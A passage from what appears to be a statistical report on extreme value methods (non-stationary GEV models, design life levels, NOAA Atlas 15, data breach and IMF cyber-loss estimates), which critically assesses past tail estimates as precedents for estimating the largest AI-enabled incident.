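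Koutsoyiannis and Montanari therefore want analysts to use a non-stationary model only if they can describe the change as a definite function of time that will hold in the future. Otherwise the model can make a forecast look more certain than it should. If analysts fit a trend to a slow fluctuation, they treat part of the river's natural variability as explained, and so allow for less variability in future years.

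In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) tested this concern on three American rivers that other researchers had used to demonstrate non-stationary methods: Little Sugar Creek in Charlotte, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in Trenton. They added confidence intervals to the published estimates. Once they counted the uncertainty from the extra parameters and from the choice of the trend's form, the non-stationary models offered no practical gain in accuracy or credibility. They also warn that a misspecified trend can easily produce physically inconsistent results. They advise using a non-stationary model only where an identifiable mechanism drives the change and will keep operating in the same way for the whole design life. Otherwise, they would keep a stationary model and widen its intervals to allow for persistence.

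Suppose that in the example from the earlier sections, with a scale of 20 and ξ of 0.2, the location starts at 100 and rises by 1 a year. By the usual large-sample formulas, 50 annual maxima estimate this slope with a standard error of about 0.17, which is precise enough to be useful. With ten maxima the standard error is about 1.9, so a typical 95% interval would run from −2.8 to 4.8. At the lower end, the location would reach zero in 36 years, which makes no sense for rainfall. These formulas assume independent years, so persistence would widen the intervals.

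Milly and colleagues answered their critics in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015). They tried to clear up misunderstandings and noted points of agreement, but did not withdraw the claim that stationarity should no longer be the default in water planning. The original article had based that claim on the physics of warming, not on trends in individual river records, and had recommended climate models as the source of information about the future.

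The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since neither recommends drawing a line through 40 annual maxima and extending it. They disagree about what to do when the general cause of change is well understood but its local effect isn't. The critics' preference for a stationary model has a drawback, because failing to find a trend is weak evidence that there is none. If the location parameter in the example rises by 0.5 a year, a standard test on a 30-year record will miss the rise about three times in four. An engineer who then assumes stationarity will put the chance of exceeding today's 50-year level during the next 50 years at 64%, when it is 75%. Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen (2014) object to this habit of guarding against false trends while ignoring the risk of missing real ones in *A risk-based approach to flood management decisions in a nonstationary world*.

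The case for dropping stationarity is probably stronger for rainfall than for floods. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so there is a physical reason to expect heavier downpours. The size of a flood also depends on how wet the soil is, how much snow lies on the ground and what people have built upstream, and these can change in different directions as the climate warms. This may be part of why the rainfall standard is changing first.

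### What replaces the 50-year level

When the distribution of the annual maximum changes over time, "the 50-year level" no longer refers to a single number. Hydrologists have proposed several replacements, which can give quite different answers for the same river. To compare them, suppose again that the location rises by 1 a year, from 100 this year to 150 in 50 years, while the scale and shape stay the same.

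The *effective return level* for a given year is the level that the year's maximum has a stated chance of exceeding. It comes from the ordinary return level formula, with that year's location μ(t) in place of μ. The effective 50-year level is 218 this year and 268 in year 50. This is easy to calculate and explain, but a structure that has to last for 50 years is exposed to a different distribution each year, and the formula doesn't combine them.

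Another replacement keeps the idea of a return period as an *expected waiting time*. Salas and Obeysekera (2014) develop it in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk for Nonstationary Hydrologic Extreme Events*. If p_t is the chance of exceeding a fixed level in year t, the average wait until the first exceedance is

E(T) = 1 + (1 − p_1) + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) + ...

With a constant p, this adds up to 1/p, the usual return period. With the rising location, the average wait for an event above 218 falls from 50 years to about 28, and the level with an average wait of 50 years rises to about 261.

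The problem is that the sum covers all future years. At a level of 261, there is nearly an even chance that the first exceedance comes after year 50, so the average wait depends on the climate well into the next century. If the location were falling steadily instead, there would be some chance that the level was never exceeded again, and the expected wait would be infinite.

The *design life level* of Rootzén and Katz, a quantile of the horizon maximum, needs only the years in which the structure will exist. For independent years with distributions G_1, G_2 and so on, the probability that the largest event in N years is no larger than z is

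G_1(z) × G_2(z) × ... × G_N(z)

which replaces the G(z)^N of the stationary case. To accept a 10% risk over 50 years, an engineer finds the z at which this product equals 0.9. Rootzén and Katz also proposed a stricter version, which keeps the risk below a chosen limit in every single year. For a 2% limit and a rising location, that means designing for the effective 50-year level in the last year, 268.

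| Quantity | Location stays at 100 | Location rises by 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective 50-year level this year | 218 | 218 |
| Effective 50-year level in year 50 | 218 | 268 |
| Chance of exceeding 218 within 50 years | 64% | 87% |
| Average wait for an event above 218 | 50 years | 28 years |
| Level with an average wait of 50 years | 218 | 261 |
| Median of the largest event in 50 years | 235 | 263 |
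| Level with a 10% chance of a larger event in 50 years | 343 | 370 |

At the 10% level, the trend adds only 27 to the design value, although the location parameter rises by 50. The shape parameter has a larger effect. With no trend, changing ξ from 0 to 0.2 raises the design value from 223 to 343. A slow, steady trend can therefore matter less than uncertainty about the tail, though this would not hold for a much faster trend.

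The design life level only combines yearly distributions, so the analyst still has to supply one for each future year. Cheng and colleagues calculate design life levels for river flows and flood insurance claims in Texas and Florida, assuming the record is approximately stationary. They find that insured losses grow much faster than flows as the design life gets longer, a difference that heavy tails alone can produce.

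### Atlas 15

With its new rainfall standard, Atlas 15, NOAA is trying to supply those future distributions for a whole country. It plans to cover storms lasting from five minutes to 60 days, with yearly exceedance probabilities as low as 0.1%, and to account for trends through 2100. The atlas has two volumes.

Volume 1 will give estimates for the present day that allow for changes seen in past observations. In the terms above, these are effective return levels for the current climate. For the pilot, which covers only Montana, NOAA used a non-stationary GEV with global temperature anomalies among its data, according to a presentation by Smith (2025). Temperature is a covariate in a model of this kind. Instead of making the location rise by a fixed amount each year, an analyst can write

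μ(t) = a + b × T(t)

where T(t) is the global temperature in year t, and estimate a and b from the record. This brings in some physics, and partly meets the critics' demand for an identifiable cause. It also avoids assuming that the climate changes at a constant rate.

Volume 2 will project the estimates into the future. NOAA plans to run climate models, convert their coarse output to a local scale, calculate the relative change in heavy rainfall, and multiply the Volume 1 estimates by it. For example, if Volume 1 gave a 100-year storm of 5 inches in a day and the models implied a 10% increase, Volume 2 would give 5.5 inches. Using only the relative change is sensible because a climate model can be wrong about a place's current rainfall and still indicate the direction and rough size of the change. This assumes that the model's percentage error stays roughly constant as the climate warms.

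According to its peer-review questionnaire, NOAA plans to organise these projections by warming level, from 1.5 to 5°C in half-degree steps. The questionnaire also asks whether users would like emissions scenarios. A table for 2°C of warming does not forecast when, or whether, the world will reach 2°C, so an engineer designing a culvert for 2070 has to decide separately how much warming to assume.

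Neither volume of Atlas 15 was available in final form when NOAA reported on its progress in May 2026. The public could use only the Montana pilot, released in September 2024 for comparison and feedback. It covers storms from one hour to ten days and probabilities down to 1%, with 90% confidence intervals, and NOAA warns that the final numbers may differ significantly. Preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states had already slipped from 2025 to the beginning of 2026, and in May NOAA postponed them to September 2026. A 60-day public review must follow before publication. The planned release of Atlas 14's thirteenth volume was about a year after its review, so final Atlas 15 estimates look unlikely before 2027. Until they appear, Atlas 14 remains the national standard.

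Part of the uncertainty is political. In June 2025, according to Smith, NOAA planned to publish only a single volume of present-day estimates. The government halted work on Volume 2 on 10 July, days after floods in Texas killed at least 135 people. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025) reports that funding returned within days, following a public outcry, but the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* describes a pause of about a month. Both volumes are now going ahead.

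NOAA also intends to update the estimates at least every ten years. For anything that can be rebuilt or adjusted, frequent updates can partly replace forecasting, since each estimate doesn't have to hold for much longer than a decade. They don't help with a bridge that has to stand for 80 years. The infrastructure law that pays for Atlas 15 also provided the money only once.

### Wave heights for French wind farms

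Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate*, go further than Atlas 15 by combining the changing yearly distributions into one number for a structure's whole life. They study significant wave height, the average height of the highest third of the waves. Offshore wind turbines have to withstand these waves for 20 years or more.

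They use winds from eight climate models to drive a separate model of ocean waves under two scenarios, one with low greenhouse gas emissions and one with very high. They correct the simulated waves against detailed reconstructions of past seas and take the largest wave height of each month, which gives twelve times as much data as annual maxima. They let the location and scale of the GEV vary smoothly with the month and the year, but hold ξ constant because it is so hard to estimate. The climate models supply the future waves, and the statistical model describes how their distribution changes, without using temperature as a covariate.

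Raillard and colleagues base the design value on the risk that engineers already accept. In a stable climate, a turbine built for the 100-year wave has a 0.99^30, or 74%, chance of not meeting a larger one in 30 years. They multiply the changing monthly distributions over 30 years and find the wave height that has the same 74% chance of not being exceeded. In a stable climate, this height would be the ordinary 100-year level, so engineers can compare the two directly. The same method applied to the 50-year level in the example above gives 247 over 50 years instead of 218.

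At the western English Channel site, the lifetime design level averages 7.4 metres for 1985 to 2014. It rises to 8.0 metres for the end of the century under low emissions and to 8.2 metres under very high emissions. Most of the models project rougher winters and calmer summers, but the design level differs between models by up to 3 metres in the Channel and the Atlantic, and by around 10 metres in the Mediterranean. Even in the Channel, the choice of climate model can affect the design level more than the average effect of climate change or the difference between the two emissions scenarios.

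The evidence at the eastern Channel site is uneven. Three of the eight models give a rising annual level, one of them only under very high emissions. Four show no long-term change, and the last gives an increase under low emissions but a decrease under very high ones. The paper reports an average rise from 6.15 to 7 metres at this site, but elsewhere describes a slight decrease. One model shifts the seasons in a way that Raillard and colleagues can't explain physically. They keep that model because their main purpose is to demonstrate the method.

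The simulations cover 1985 to 2014 and 2081 to 2100, which is also a problem for anyone who wants to use these numbers now. A wind farm that opens in 2027 and lasts 30 years will operate entirely between those two periods.

### Forecasting the covariate

If a model ties extremes to a covariate, its forecasts are only as good as the forecast of the covariate. Suppose an analyst knows that the location in the running example rises by exactly 25 for each degree of warming. The effective 50-year level 50 years from now will be 243 if the world warms by one degree over that period and 293 if it warms by three. No amount of rainfall data can narrow that range, because the amount of warming depends on future emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them.

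Hydrologists can forecast global temperature fairly well. Climate models rest on known physics, several research groups build them separately, and temperature changes slowly enough that it will not depart enormously from forecasts in the next decade or two. An analyst of AI-enabled incidents could make the location parameter depend on the number of deployed systems in the same way, but would need to forecast that number 30 years ahead without a comparable physical theory.

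A more modest alternative, following the use of warming levels in Atlas 15, is to estimate a 50-year level for ten times today's AI use without predicting when use will reach that point. This still assumes that the recorded relationship between use and harm would hold far beyond the range of the record.

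## Data breaches: an estimated maximum that was soon exceeded

Data breaches, in which an organisation leaks personal information or hackers steal it, resemble AI-enabled incidents more closely than floods do, because in both the technology changes within years and many of the people responsible are trying to cause harm. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) used extreme value theory to estimate that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records (items of personal information such as an account or a card number). They expected this maximum to grow by half in five years. Before the end of 2017, Yahoo had disclosed one breach of 500 million accounts and another of 3 billion.

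### How the data gave a finite limit

Wheatley and colleagues merged two public databases of breaches at organisations around the world. They dated each breach by when it became public and used those from January 2007 to mid-April 2015. They left out almost 40% of the events because their size was unknown. Of the rest, 619 exceeded 50,000 records. These large breaches were less than a tenth of all events but contained more than 99% of the stolen or exposed records. About 76 of them became public each year, and that number barely grew.

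They then applied the threshold method to the natural logarithm of breach size. On this scale, ξ is exactly zero for an ordinary Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding a size falls as a power of that size, and a negative ξ again implies a finite limit. At a threshold u of 15.5, or about 5.4 million records, 50 breaches remained. The estimate of ξ was −0.61, with a standard error of 0.18, and the scale β was 2.24. The limit is then

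u − β/ξ = 15.5 + 2.24/0.61 = 19.17

and e^19.17 is about 212 million records.

A small error in the logarithm of the limit becomes a large error in the number of records. If ξ were one standard error closer to zero, at −0.43, and the scale parameter stayed the same, the limit would rise from 19.2 to 20.7 in logarithms, or from 212 million to nearly a billion records. This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because errors in the scale and shape parameters partly cancel. But the standard error is doubtful, since the usual large-sample theory fails when ξ is below −0.5.

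Wheatley and colleagues did not assume that the limit was fixed. They let the scale change with time, which moves the limit and leaves ξ constant. They compared a constant limit with one whose logarithm rises by the same amount each year and one whose logarithm rises more and more slowly. The slowing version fitted best, with ξ at −0.78 and

β(t) = 1.60 + 0.65 ln t

where t is the number of years since the start of 2007. Dividing 0.65 by 0.78 gives 0.83, so the limit in records grows in proportion to t^0.83. From 2015 (t = 8) to 2020 (t = 13), this is a factor of about 1.5, which would take the limit to roughly 300 million.

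The evidence that the limit was growing was fairly good. The estimated slope was many times too large to be due to chance, but a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether an extra parameter improves the fit enough to justify including it, gave a borderline p-value of 0.05. A separate model of all 619 breaches also supported a growing limit.

That second model was a Pareto distribution cut off at the limit, in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls roughly as x^(−α). The estimate of α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so the tail was getting heavier. Without a cut-off, any α below 1 gives an infinite mean, so the average breach depends heavily on where the limit is. With the 2015 values and a limit of 224 million records, the average large breach has about 6.3 million records. Raising the limit alone to 3 billion increases that average to about 32 million. An insurer who set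 premiums using the lower limit would charge about a fifth as much as one who used the higher limit.

### Yahoo and the other breaches above 200 million

In September 2016 Yahoo disclosed a breach of 500 million accounts. In December it disclosed an older breach, from August 2013, which it estimated had affected more than a billion accounts. AP's *Yahoo says 2013 breach affected all 3 billion of its accounts* (2017) reports the final revision, to 3 billion, in October 2017. DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017) reports that Yahoo's new owner, Verizon, had obtained "new intelligence" during an investigation with outside forensic experts.

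Yahoo was not the only exception. Jung (2020), in *Essays on Risk Modeling and Aggregation with a Focus on Cyber Risk*, lists nine breaches of more than 200 million records as events of the last five years. One dates from 2011, so the correct count for 2014 to 2018 is eight. The table gives the sizes and reporting dates from Jung's list and adds when each breach took place.

| Organisation | Became public | Took place | Records (millions) |
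|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | April 2011 | March 2011 | 250 |
| Multiple organisations | August 2014 | 2014 or earlier | 1,000 |
| MySpace | May 2016 | 2013 or earlier | 360 |
| Yahoo | September 2016 | late 2014 | 500 |
| FriendFinder | November 2016 | October 2016 | 412 |
| Yahoo | December 2016 | August 2013 | 3,000 |
| Multiple organisations (accidental disclosure) | March 2017 | 2017 or earlier | 1,370 |
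| Exactis (accidental disclosure) | July 2018 | 2018 or earlier | 340 |
| Marriott | November 2018 | 2014 to 2018 | 327 |

Six of the breaches in the table are a fair test of the estimate, because they happened at single organisations and became public after April 2015. All six are larger than 300 million, the level that the limit was supposed to reach only in 2020. Two other rows combine records from several organisations, while Wheatley and colleagues studied breaches at individual ones. The Epsilon breach is not a fair test either, because it was public long before their data ended. The largest value in their data was about 152 million, so they must have had a smaller figure for Epsilon or none at all.

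The forecasts of total losses also failed. The best-fitting model predicted about 600 million breached records for all of 2016, with a standard deviation of about 250 million. The two Yahoo breaches disclosed that year totaled 3.5 billion.

### Why the limit was too low

Late reporting is part of the explanation. The largest breach in the table took place 20 months before the data ended, but it could not have been included because it was not yet public. MySpace's breach and Yahoo's breach of 500 million had also happened by April 2015, and the intruders were already inside Marriott's reservation system. If the data had included the breach of 3 billion, the fitted limit could not have been close to 200 million. With the scale at 2.24, a breach of that size is possible only if ξ is above −0.35.

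Delays like this are common, though usually shorter. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, measured the time between a breach and its entry in one of the databases. For 214 breaches added in the second half of 2012, the median delay was 49 days and the average was 190, but a tenth took more than 570 days. The delay did not vary noticeably with the size of the breach. Yahoo's breach took more than three years to become public, and its final size took another ten months to emerge.

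A single late report can make a year's entry in a series of annual maxima wrong. An analyst working from this data in 2015 would have entered at most 152 million for 2013, but the correct entry was about 20 times larger. An analyst cannot know whether an event still missing from the data is small or the largest of the year.

Companies' growing stores of personal data are another, probably smaller, part of the explanation. In a 2019 follow-up, Wheatley and colleagues found that hacks of more than a million records in the United States became about 19% more frequent each year from 2005 to 2017. The growth in data may help explain some of the later breaches, but not Yahoo's, because the 3 billion accounts already existed in August 2013.

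The method also tends to place the limit close to the largest observation. For a Pareto distribution with a cut-off, maximum likelihood always puts the cut-off exactly there, since a higher one would spread the same probability over sizes that nobody has seen. The threshold method has a similar weakness when ξ is below −1, because the fitted density then rises without bound towards the endpoint, and the likelihood is highest when the endpoint equals the largest event. Wheatley and colleagues report values below −1 for thresholds above 16, or about 9 million records. They describe the estimated maximum as "hugging" the data and take this as evidence that breaches had reached a real limit, but a poorly determined limit would produce the same pattern.

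In 2019, Wheatley and colleagues repeated the analysis with US breaches up to September 2017. They still argued that there must be a maximum, because a breach can't be larger than the largest store of data. But they now put the maximum in the tens of billions of records, around a hundred times the first estimate, and expected it to grow. Their new fit used a cut-off of 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack, but they chose 10 billion for forecasting.

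They also found that a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, fitted the largest hacks since 2014 about as well as the Pareto with a cut-off. Only the Pareto without a cut-off fitted clearly worse. This weakens the original argument, because the strong evidence for a limit came from comparing a straight Pareto tail with the same tail cut off. A straight tail would also fit poorly if the true tail bent downwards but never ended. The logarithms of a lognormal sample also tend to give a negative ξ.

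Wheatley and colleagues warned in the 2016 paper that the limit "may not be entirely valid", because the theory can't account for a kind of event that has not yet appeared in the data. They gave the example of Facebook, which then held data on 1.4 billion users, seven times their estimated maximum. They noted that such companies had far better security than most, which is a good reason to think a total breach unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

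### Maxima that tested as stationary

Jung tried the block-maximum approach instead, using the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database of US breaches from 2005 to 2018. Jung removed events that lacked a recorded size or a known cause, which left 6,047 breaches, and then took the largest from each week, fortnight and month. The monthly maxima gave 168 values, whereas annual maxima would have given only 14.

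Three standard tests classified the series as stationary. But when Jung tested the sizes of all breaches over time, other tests detected an abrupt change in January 2014. The distributions fitted to the maxima also differed before and after that date, with a shape parameter that was on average 47.5% higher afterwards. The table shows the monthly series. Its last column gives the level that a monthly maximum has a 1.7% chance of exceeding, which would happen about once in 60 months.

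| Period | Median monthly maximum | Largest | Five-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | 310,500 | 250 million | 118 million |
| 2014–2018 | 3.96 million | 3 billion | 372 billion |
| 2005–2018 | 625,000 | 3 billion | 2.05 billion |

A series can pass the stationarity tests even though its median has risen thirteenfold. Two of the tests check for a unit root, which means that each month's value starts from the previous month's, so shocks accumulate. Monthly maxima don't behave like this, since a month with a breach of 3 billion is usually followed by an ordinary one. These two tests therefore reject a unit root easily, whether or not the typical maximum or the tail has changed.

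The third test assumes that the series is stationary and looks for evidence against this. It compares the series' drift away from its average with its overall variability. One month of 3 billion adds so much variability that the test can miss a large shift among the other months. All three tests rely on theory that requires a finite variance, but every distribution that Jung fitted to the maxima has an infinite mean.

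Jung points out that the break was in the sizes of all breaches, not in the series of maxima. This is correct, but the fits to the maxima changed as well. Calculating a return level also requires assuming that the whole distribution stays the same, which is a much stronger condition than being "stationary" in the sense of these tests.

The date of the break also depends on when breaches were reported. The database lists Yahoo's largest breach under December 2016 and MySpace's under May 2016, although both took place before 2014. Listing them by when they happened would raise the largest value in the earlier period from 250 million to 3 billion. Some of the apparent change in 2014 is therefore due to late reporting.

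Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, compared three databases and corrected for reporting delays. They found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades, and that the rise in frequency was much steeper after the correction. They found no significant increase in the severity of losses overall, because there were also many more small incidents, but the tail of malicious incidents had become heavier.

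Maxima can rise a great deal when breaches become more frequent, even if the distribution of their sizes stays the same. If that distribution has a Pareto tail with exponent α, the largest of n breaches grows roughly as n^(1/α). With an α of 0.4, doubling the number of breaches makes the typical maximum about 5.7 times larger. An analyst who looked only at the maxima might conclude that hackers had become much more capable, when only the number of breaches had changed.

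### Seven times the earlier estimate

Jung's main result is a five-year return level of 2.05 billion records for the whole period, about seven times the 300 million implied by Wheatley and colleagues. The disagreement is larger than a factor of seven suggests, because the 300 million was supposed to be a ceiling that no breach could exceed, while the largest breach in five years will more likely than not exceed 2.05 billion.

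However, the headline does not follow from the parameters printed beside it. For the monthly series over the whole period, the thesis gives a location of 318,979, a scale of 305,943 and a ξ of 1.661. These values produce a five-year level of about 158 million, lower than the earlier estimate. The printed parameters are probably wrong, because the one-, three- and five-year levels that Jung reports are consistent with a ξ of about 2.2. The record supports the larger figure. If the five-year level were 158 million, we would expect about three of the 168 months to have a breach above that size, but nine had a breach of more than 200 million.

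The published version, *Extreme Data Breach Losses* (Jung, 2021), uses a large private database and checks the model against public data. It again finds stationary maxima, a heavy tail, a break around 2014 and a five-year loss "substantially larger" than the Pareto estimate. Because the databases agree, an error in one of them is less likely to explain these results, although *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* argues that nobody can verify whether either group's sources are complete.

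Jung concludes that threshold methods seriously underestimate extreme breaches, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The earlier estimate used data that ended before the Yahoo disclosures, so any method would have given a lower answer. Jung also ran a threshold model on the newer data, but compared its quantiles for individual breaches with quantiles for monthly maxima. At about 36 breaches a month, a size exceeded by one breach in a thousand will be exceeded about every 28 months, not every 60. In theory, threshold and maxima methods estimate the same tail, and the threshold, the period and the treatment of missing events probably matter more than which method is used.

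The estimate for 2014 to 2018 errs on the high side instead. The GEV fitted those 60 monthly maxima badly, so Jung used a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ at 3.46, which gives a five-year level of 372 billion records, or nearly 50 for every person then alive. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.58. If the scale stays fixed, a 95% interval for ξ gives five-year levels from about 5 billion to 27 trillion records. The period most relevant to the future has too little data for a usable estimate.

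### Limits from the data and limits from the world

The limit of 200 million records, like the 33.2 feet at Hartford, was only the point where a fitted curve reached zero, and later events exceeded it. A physical limit comes from knowing how much there is to lose. For a breach at one company, that limit is the number of records the company holds. Yahoo's breach reached it by affecting all 3 billion accounts registered with its services, as Hackett (2017) reports in *Yahoo Raises Breach Estimate to Full 3 Billion Accounts*.

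Someone could have worked out such a limit in 2015 without fitting a curve, by finding which organisation held the most accounts. Using Facebook's 1.4 billion users would have set the limit too low, because Yahoo had 3 billion accounts. A limit based on one company also fails if a single event exposes data from several, as might happen through a shared supplier. A physical limit also gives no probability, so it would not have shown how likely Yahoo was to lose all its accounts.

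Physical limits can also change. The world's population, which changes slowly, limits how many people one failure of an AI system could harm. The system's number of users would be a tighter limit on how many users the failure could harm directly, but that number can multiply within a few years, and it excludes people the system affects who don't use it.

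## The IMF's model of the largest yearly cyber loss

The number of stolen records is a poor guide to harm. A company may lose little money when someone steals a million old passwords, and far more when an attack shuts down its computers for a week. Dollar losses make incidents easier to compare. In April 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a chapter on cyber risk in which Barbosa, Chen and colleagues fitted a GEV to the largest dollar loss of each year. This is probably the closest precedent for estimating the largest AI-enabled incident from yearly maxima, because the technology changes fast, victims often keep their losses secret, and some of the incidents already involve AI. In January 2024, for example, scammers used a deepfake video call to trick employees of a multinational firm into sending them $26 million.

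The median direct loss that firms reported was about $0.4 million, and three quarters of the losses were below $2.8 million, but a few reached hundreds of millions. Direct losses include repairs, ransoms, fines and income lost during the disruption, but not damage to a firm's reputation or future business, so these figures are probably too low.

### From 6,949 losses to 46 observations

The losses come from Advisen, a commercial database of cyber incidents. The sample contains 6,949 losses in 13 countries, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan, according to the chapter's technical annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024). The chapter gives the period as 2012 to 2021, but the annex gives it as 2012 to 2022. The IMF leaves out countries with fewer than ten recorded losses a year, so the results describe places where cyber incidents are common and firms report them.

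For each country and year, the IMF took the largest loss at a single firm and divided it by the average operating income of firms in that country. This makes large and small economies easier to compare and removes growth in losses that comes only from inflation or from firms getting bigger. Dividing each loss by the victim's own income would have been better, but the IMF could not match enough victims to their financial accounts.

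The location and scale of the GEV then depend on the country c and the year t:

μ = β_c + β · X_ct

σ = exp(γ_c + γ · X_ct)

Here β_c and γ_c are constants for each country, and X_ct is a list of covariates. In the preferred version, the covariates are the country's rank by GDP, a United Nations index of telecommunications infrastructure, and a measure of geopolitical alignment based on votes in the UN General Assembly. The shape parameter ξ is the same for every country and year. The estimation is Bayesian and uses a wide prior on ξ with no upper limit. Unlike some methods for short records, it therefore doesn't rule out an infinite mean in advance.

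Taking maxima leaves few observations. The annex lists only 46 for the preferred version, apparently one for each usable combination of country and year, although 13 countries over ten years would give 130. If those 46 include all 13 countries, the model has 33 parameters: 26 country constants, six coefficients for the covariates, and ξ. Pooling countries is a sensible way to compensate for a short record, but here most of the extra data is used to estimate how the countries differ.

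The covariates and country constants improved the estimate of the tail. ξ is 2.12 without either and 1.57 with the country constants alone, using the same 57 observations, so some of the apparent heaviness came from mixing countries with very different typical losses. The four versions with covariates give 1.33, 0.88, 1.15 and 1.32, though they also use 11 fewer observations.

The IMF preferred the version with ξ at 1.32, citing two standard measures of fit, the AIC and BIC, and "the intuitiveness of the results". Lower values are better, but both measures are clearly lowest for the version with ξ at 0.88 (an AIC of 443, against 461), which appears to use an index of education instead of geopolitical alignment. The mean is finite at 0.88 and infinite at 1.32, but both estimates are within two standard deviations of 1, so neither version shows conclusively whether the mean is finite.

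### The rise from 2017 to 2021

To get one distribution for all the countries, the IMF averaged their location and scale parameters, giving more weight to countries with larger maximum losses. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| Largest loss at one firm in a country | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, median year | 58 | 141 |
| All firms, ten-year level | 536 | 2,490 |
| Financial firms, median year | 21 | 152 |
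| Financial firms, ten-year level | 285 | 2,247 |

For 2021, the median is about half the average firm's yearly operating income, and the ten-year level is about eight times that income.

In the table, the median for the largest loss in 2021 is higher for financial firms ($152 million) than for all firms ($141 million). That can't be right for any single country, because financial firms are a subset of all firms. The two fits presumably weight the countries differently or contain estimation errors at least as large as this gap.

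The cause of the increase is also unclear. The model has no term for the year, so a country's estimated distribution can change only when its covariates or its firms' average income change. The combined distribution can also change when the weights on the countries change. No covariate measures the number of attacks, the number of connected systems or attackers' skill. A country's rank by GDP hardly changes in four years. Better infrastructure goes with a lower location parameter, the opposite of what we would expect if it only increased exposure. The IMF suggests that countries with better infrastructure are also better prepared. This is plausible, but the infrastructure index would then reflect both exposure and defence, which could grow at different rates in future.

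According to the annex, the ten-year level also fluctuates substantially from year to year. Comparing only 2017 with 2021 therefore makes the rise look steadier than it was.

### Extending the estimate to 50 years

The IMF did not estimate any loss rarer than the ten-year loss, so the following extension is an illustration based on its median and ten-year level for 2021. With the shape ξ fixed, these two figures determine the location μ and scale σ. The return level is then μ + (σ/ξ)([−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ) − 1), where p is the yearly chance of a larger loss.

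With ξ at 1.32, this expression is 0.62 for the median (p = 0.5) and 18.50 for the ten-year level (p = 0.1). The two levels differ by $2,349 million, so σ/ξ is 2,349 divided by 17.88, or about 131. The scale σ is then about 173, and the location μ is about 59. For the 50-year level (p = 0.02) the expression is 171.5, which gives

59 + 131.4 × 171.5 ≈ 22,600

or about $23 billion. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest values of ξ in the annex, in billions of dollars.

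| Shape ξ | 50-year level | Median of the largest loss in 50 years | Level with a 10% chance of a larger loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 12 | 17 | 90 |
| 1.32 | 23 | 37 | 448 |
| 2.12 | 79 | 176 | 9,600 |

All three rows match the IMF's figures for 2021 exactly, but they differ from one another by a factor of about seven at the 50-year level and by more than a hundred in the last column. The 50-year level in the middle row is not much less than the $28 billion in direct losses that Barbosa and colleagues count for all incidents worldwide since 2020. The $9.6 trillion in the bottom row is not a believable loss for one firm, and a loss near that size would fall mostly on people outside the firm.

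These figures are also approximate because they come from a GEV with the average parameters of several countries. That distribution does not describe the maximum in any one country, and its quantiles are not the average of the countries' quantiles. The table also does not include the uncertainty in the two levels it starts from.

The table's most important assumption is that conditions stay as they were in 2021 for 50 years. The same calculation with the 2017 figures and ξ at 1.32 gives a 50-year level of $4.6 billion. The estimate rose fivefold in four years, nearly as large a change as the whole range of ξ produced. Covariates don't remove this problem, since using them for a later year requires forecasting them. Extending the recent rise would be no better, because if the scale kept growing fivefold every four years, it would be more than a hundred times larger after 12 years.

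### What an infinite mean implies

With ξ above 1, the model has an infinite mean, although no firm can lose an infinite amount. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend such models, arguing that they often fit large losses better than the alternatives. They cite earlier estimates that correspond to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7 for cyber losses and similar values for nuclear accidents.

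As with data breaches, a cap on losses makes the mean finite but dependent on the cap. In the illustration with ξ at 1.32, the average yearly maximum is about $0.95 billion with a cap of $10 billion, $2.1 billion with a cap of $100 billion, and $4.1 billion with a cap of $1 trillion. Most of the average comes from events that have almost never happened, so no one can tell from past losses which figure to use.

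An infinite mean is a serious problem for insurers, who normally start from the expected loss when they set a premium. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, explain that it leaves insurers without that starting point, and that a reinsurer taking on the whole risk would face the same difficulty. They interpret the infinite mean as a sign that the mathematical model has reached its limits, not as a literal prediction. A contract can still cap what the insurer pays, but the customer then bears the losses above the cap. They also report that in a survey of 182 French cyber insurance claims, payouts came to 167% of premiums, but would have come to 85% without the four largest claims.

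Return levels are quantiles, so they don't require a finite mean, and every row of the table above has a 50-year level. Planners can therefore still use a model with ξ above 1 to estimate how large the worst incident might be. But they can't use it to compare expected losses with the cost of a safeguard unless they assume an upper limit on losses.

### A tail that bends down

The GEV with ξ above zero has a tail that continues as a power of the size for ever. von Skarczinski, Raschke and Teuteberg (2023), in *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations*, tried a version in which the tail eventually falls off faster. Their "tempered" GEV is

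G(x) = exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/β] × [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The only change is the extra exponential factor. For losses far below β, this factor is close to 1, so the curve behaves like an ordinary GEV. For losses far above β, it sharply reduces the probability, which also makes the mean finite.

The data came from telephone interviews with 5,000 German organisations in 2018 and 2019. Any organisation with more than nine employees could be chosen, including those whose losses would never reach a public database. Interviewers asked about the most severe cyberattack of the past 12 months, so each answer is one organisation's annual maximum. Of the 4,382 organisations that gave usable answers, 805 reported a loss. Their median loss was €1,400, and the largest was about €2 million.

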